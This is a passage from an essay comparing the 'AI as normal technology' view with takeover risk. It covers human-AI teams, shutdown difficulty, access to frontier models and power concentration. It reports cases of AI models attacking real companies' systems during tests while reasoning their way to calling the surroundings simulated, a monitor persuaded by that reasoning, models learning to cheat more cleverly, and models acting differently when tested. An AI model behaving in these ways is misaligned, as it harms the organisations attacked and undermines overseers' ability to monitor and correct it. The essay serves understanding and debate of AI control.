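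They also expect businesses to want control, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. An AI would also have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

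The essay leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor think needs its own analysis. It also describes only one stage of the future, in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025. They say they don't know what comes after that.

### Do people add anything to a capable AI?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, objects that the claim about people acting with AI is true by definition. If we always compare an AI with a person who has the same AI, every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person. The reply mentions predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before the program AlphaFold reached about 90%. AlphaFold outperformed biologists who already had software. But biologists can now use AlphaFold too, which on Narayanan and Kapoor's definition makes them as good at the task as it is.

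We can test the claim by asking whether people with AI do better than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but somewhat worse than the better of the two alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The two together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, perhaps because those people could tell when to trust it.

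Most of those experiments used AI much weaker than today's, but later ones with language models have found the same problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who had only their usual reference works. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested 1,298 members of the public. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of the cases. People using the same models named one in under 35%, no better than people without them, partly because they left out important details when describing the case to the model.

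Both studies somewhat overstate the AI's ability, because someone had already examined the imaginary patient and written up the facts. A more recent case is better evidence for human-AI teams. Alpöge guided the early approach to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although he could no longer keep up with Claude near the end.

A little arithmetic shows why it gets harder to help as AI improves. Suppose an AI is right with probability a. A person reviewing its answers corrects a share c of its errors but wrongly overrules a share w of its correct answers. The team is then right with probability

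a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

which is higher than a only if w is less than c(1 − a)/a. The table shows that limit for a person who corrects half of the AI's errors.

| How often the AI is right | Share of correct answers the person can overrule before the team does worse than the AI |
|---|---|
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% |

In chess, people at first improved on computers' play but eventually had nothing to add. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he introduced a form of chess in which each player used a computer. These human-computer teams, called centaurs, did well for years. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against opponents who included grandmasters with computers. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Kasparov was still arguing in 2017 that centaurs could beat the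 strongest computer, but the human partner had become useless around 2013. That date is hard to confirm because top players who all use engines now draw nearly every game.

If this estimate is about right, people could still contribute for some fifteen years after a computer beat the chess champion. They may be useful for longer in work where the goal is less clear than checkmate, since someone has to decide what counts as a good result. But a team of a person and an AI is not guaranteed to stay ahead of the AI alone. The person can always match the AI by accepting whatever it proposes, but then the AI is in effect making the decisions.

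### When the tool chooses the steps

An AI agent gets a goal and works out its own steps, including ones that nobody thought to forbid. A bulldozer, by contrast, can knock down the wrong house only if someone drives it there. Some older machines do act without a driver. Autopilots adjust a plane's course, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone can follow, but engineers decided in advance what these machines could do.

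An AI can also use tools, the ability that Narayanan and Kapoor say makes human intelligence special. Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Deutsch, objects that the most powerful people are rarely the cleverest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that powerful people can't raise their own intelligence much, so they hire physicists. An AI could likewise hire people or other AIs.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases where its models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left the models connected.

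In the case that worried Anthropic most, the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In another case, the model correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed, almost without question, that attacking it was part of the exercise. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

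These models were closer to tools that chose harmful steps their users never intended, and none was a rival to humanity. Each was trying to finish its task, and Anthropic found no sign of other goals, cooperation between models or attempts to hide what they had done.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that ordinary precautions would probably have been enough. Anthropic believes that nothing would have happened if the test systems had been isolated as planned, and the blocking monitors it has since built reliably catch such actions. But the owners didn't notice the failure at once, whereas they would with the robot and the paperclips. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

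Owners also don't always respond to bad behaviour by keeping a system out of use until they have redesigned it. The AI Futures Project cites Grok, a chatbot built into a social network, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after an update. The company briefly took it down, then brought it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The forecasters think the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads, and that the most important of these users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance doesn't cover armed forces.

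The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful while AI is close to the human level, because it gives people time to find something better. It thinks the same methods would fail against a superintelligence, and compares this to the difference between ordinary computer security and espionage. A good password and a spam filter are enough against most criminals, but an intelligence agency facing a hostile state also has to make sure that its own employees aren't working for the other side. Likewise, the project wants AI that has no wish to defeat its operators, so that they don't have to rely on stopping it.

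Both sides accept that control could work for a long time if AI stayed fairly limited. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to increase indefinitely, so their position depends on methods of control improving at least as fast. They are hopeful that this will happen because AI can help detect deception as well as commit it, and because defenders can examine a system from the inside.

### Designing, inspecting and switching off

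The largest difference between the two cases favours us. People can, at least in part, design AI, read its thoughts, train it to want different things, and switch it off. Chimpanzees could do none of these things to the first humans.

But making something doesn't guarantee that its makers can keep control of it. Breeders in Brazil chose African honeybees for a breeding programme, kept them in hives and could have destroyed them at any time until 26 swarms escaped in 1957. By 1990 the swarms' descendants had reached Texas. A maker's advantages have to keep working for as long as the thing exists, so it matters how well each of them works now.

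Training works, but imperfectly. When Anthropic recreated the worst incident in a simulation, the model involved did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models may have recognised that it was a simulation, which would make the 30% less worrying. Extra training on respecting boundaries also reduced biased reasoning, but Anthropic could not find the root cause of the original behaviour. The introduction to Christiano's lectures warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

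Testing shows developers only part of how a model will behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and that more capable models are better at spotting artificial ones. A model that knows it is being tested may act differently elsewhere, though not always worse. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was checking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still informative. But Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as that in its incidents.

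People can also read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, which no chimpanzee could do with a human, but Anthropic found an unexpected weakness in relying on it. The company had an AI monitor that read other models' reasoning and actions to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. When tested on the worst incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to have one AI watch another therefore requires a monitor that isn't easily persuaded. Questioning the model afterwards was also unreliable, because it admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

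The makers of today's models can easily switch off a single program. That would be much harder if copies were running on computers the makers didn't control, or if hospitals and power grids had come to depend on the program. Christiano argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds, and thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

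Independent reviewers have tried to judge how much protection these advantages give in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. The estimate went from very low in February to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed that claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

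Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. Their reason for agreeing still matters more here than their agreement. If people are safe mainly because AI can't yet do enough damage, that protection will weaken as AI improves, and people will have to rely much more than they do now on being its makers.

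### People with AI and people without it

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will stay a tool, the forager comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because foragers have met people with better tools many times. British colonists settled in Tasmania in 1803. Within about thirty years, violence and disease had killed nearly all of its several thousand Aboriginal inhabitants, and the colonial government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island. The survivors, whose descendants live in Tasmania today, had lost control of their country to people with the same kind of brain. Like the Spanish conquests, this was a case of some humans gaining power over others.

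Narayanan and Kapoor say that if AI is normal technology, the risks that deserve most attention come from people and organisations using it for their own ends, which could mean mass surveillance, greater inequality or support for authoritarian rule. They also think that one company controlling nearly everyone's devices would be a bigger problem than the accidents its AI might cause.

Access to the strongest AI is already unequal. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company offered them only to selected partners in the meantime, so that those partners could strengthen their defences against hackers. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that the first of these models could have given attackers previously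 unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. Anthropic could have exploited those flaws itself, and Mowshowitz credits the company with refusing great power.

The refusal probably protected a lot of people. But for about four months, a private company decided who could use a tool that powerful, and everyone else had to rely on its judgement. Outsiders may not know what such tools can do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell.

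Control over AI could also give rulers a power that earlier technology did not. A king with better weapons still needed soldiers to carry them and clerks to collect taxes, and those people could stop him if enough of them refused. A government or company that used obedient AI agents for its work would need far fewer people to cooperate. Making AI perfectly obedient would help with the gorilla problem, but it would also remove one of the oldest limits on what powerful people can do to everyone else.

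This is why the two sides recommend nearly opposite policies. If the main danger is a superintelligence that nobody controls, it makes sense to let only a few closely supervised organisations build the most capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would concentrate power in the way they fear, and would rather make capable AI widely available. Once a model's files are public, its makers can no longer switch off every copy, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that spreading AI widely could help a superintelligence get out of control, if one is possible.
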